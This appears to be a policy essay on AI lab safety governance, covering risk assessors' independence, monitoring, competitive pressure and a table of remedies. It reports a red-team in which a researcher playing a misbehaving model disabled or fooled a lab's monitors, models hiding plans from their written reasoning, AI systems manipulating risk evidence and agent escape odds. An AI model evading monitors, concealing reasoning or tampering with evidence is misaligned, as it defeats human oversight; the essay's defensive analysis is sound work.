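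METR tested how well Anthropic's monitors would cope with deliberate deception. One of its researchers worked inside the company for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. That protection depends on models continuing to reveal their plans in their written reasoning, and OpenAI has already found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to do so.

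Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy anticipates the problem. It says that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the work on which risk assessments rest, and that they might also be good at deception. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and careful attention to the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of that evidence. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. But Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold to which the recommendation applies.

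Assessors could reduce shared mistakes by using a different developer's model as the reviewer, although models trained on similar data may miss the same faults. They could also plant known faults in the records and count how many the AI reviewer finds. If it found 45 out of 50, they would know it misses about one in ten faults of that kind. People should also read a random sample of the raw records, and companies should store the originals where the models under assessment can't change them. A careful integrated team could insist on all these measures, just as an independent risk function could.

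### Risks that executives know about and accept

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the emails and reported the exchange in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026).

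Changing this decision would have required a veto over risky tests, held by someone who cared less about the release date. A separate reporting line would have changed little, because the warning had already reached the top, and a veto over launches wouldn't have covered a decision about the conditions of a test.

Even the board may share the executives' priorities. Employees raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and directors over several years about how easily outsiders could obtain its technology. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one person told the newspaper that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. California's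 lawsuit against the company, filed in November, alleges more broadly that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Executives are sometimes right to accept a risk, since every launch carries some, but people outside the company bear much of the harm. Clear legal limits on that risk, and liability for companies that exceed them, would address this problem more directly than giving the same executives another report.

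Competition can influence an independent assessor in the same way as a chief executive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument about rivals, but extra approvals don't stop an attacker from using a rival's model instead.

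The argument is much weaker for accidents involving a company's own agents. If four developers each have an independent 1% yearly chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year is about 3.9%. If one developer stops the dangerous work while the other three continue, that chance falls to about 3.0%. A risk officer could therefore reasonably consider rivals' models when judging the risk of misuse, but shouldn't accept poor containment just because rivals also have it. Where rivals determine the total risk, the remedy is a rule that applies to every developer.

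| Where separation fails | Best available remedy | Role of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Danger arises in training, tests or internal use | Require consent at those stages and assess the whole company regularly | Useful if the person giving consent is outside research management |
| Assessors depend on builders | Give assessors a legal right of access, agree redaction rules in advance and fund training | Needs outside support to work |
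| Builders stop looking or keep quiet | Make builders write the safety case and sign a list of known doubts | Can cause the problem; builders must keep responsibility |
| Updates outnumber thorough reviews | Review major changes fully, compare small ones with the last fully reviewed version and allow urgent repairs | Useful for major changes and random checks |
| AI does much of the analysis | Use different models, plant known faults, protect the records and have people read samples | Does little by itself; the tools must differ too |
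| Executives know the risk and accept it | Set legal limits and make companies liable for harm | A veto helps only if it covers the decision and the board can't easily lift it |
| Rivals' releases drive the choice | Apply the same rule to every developer | Not the remedy |
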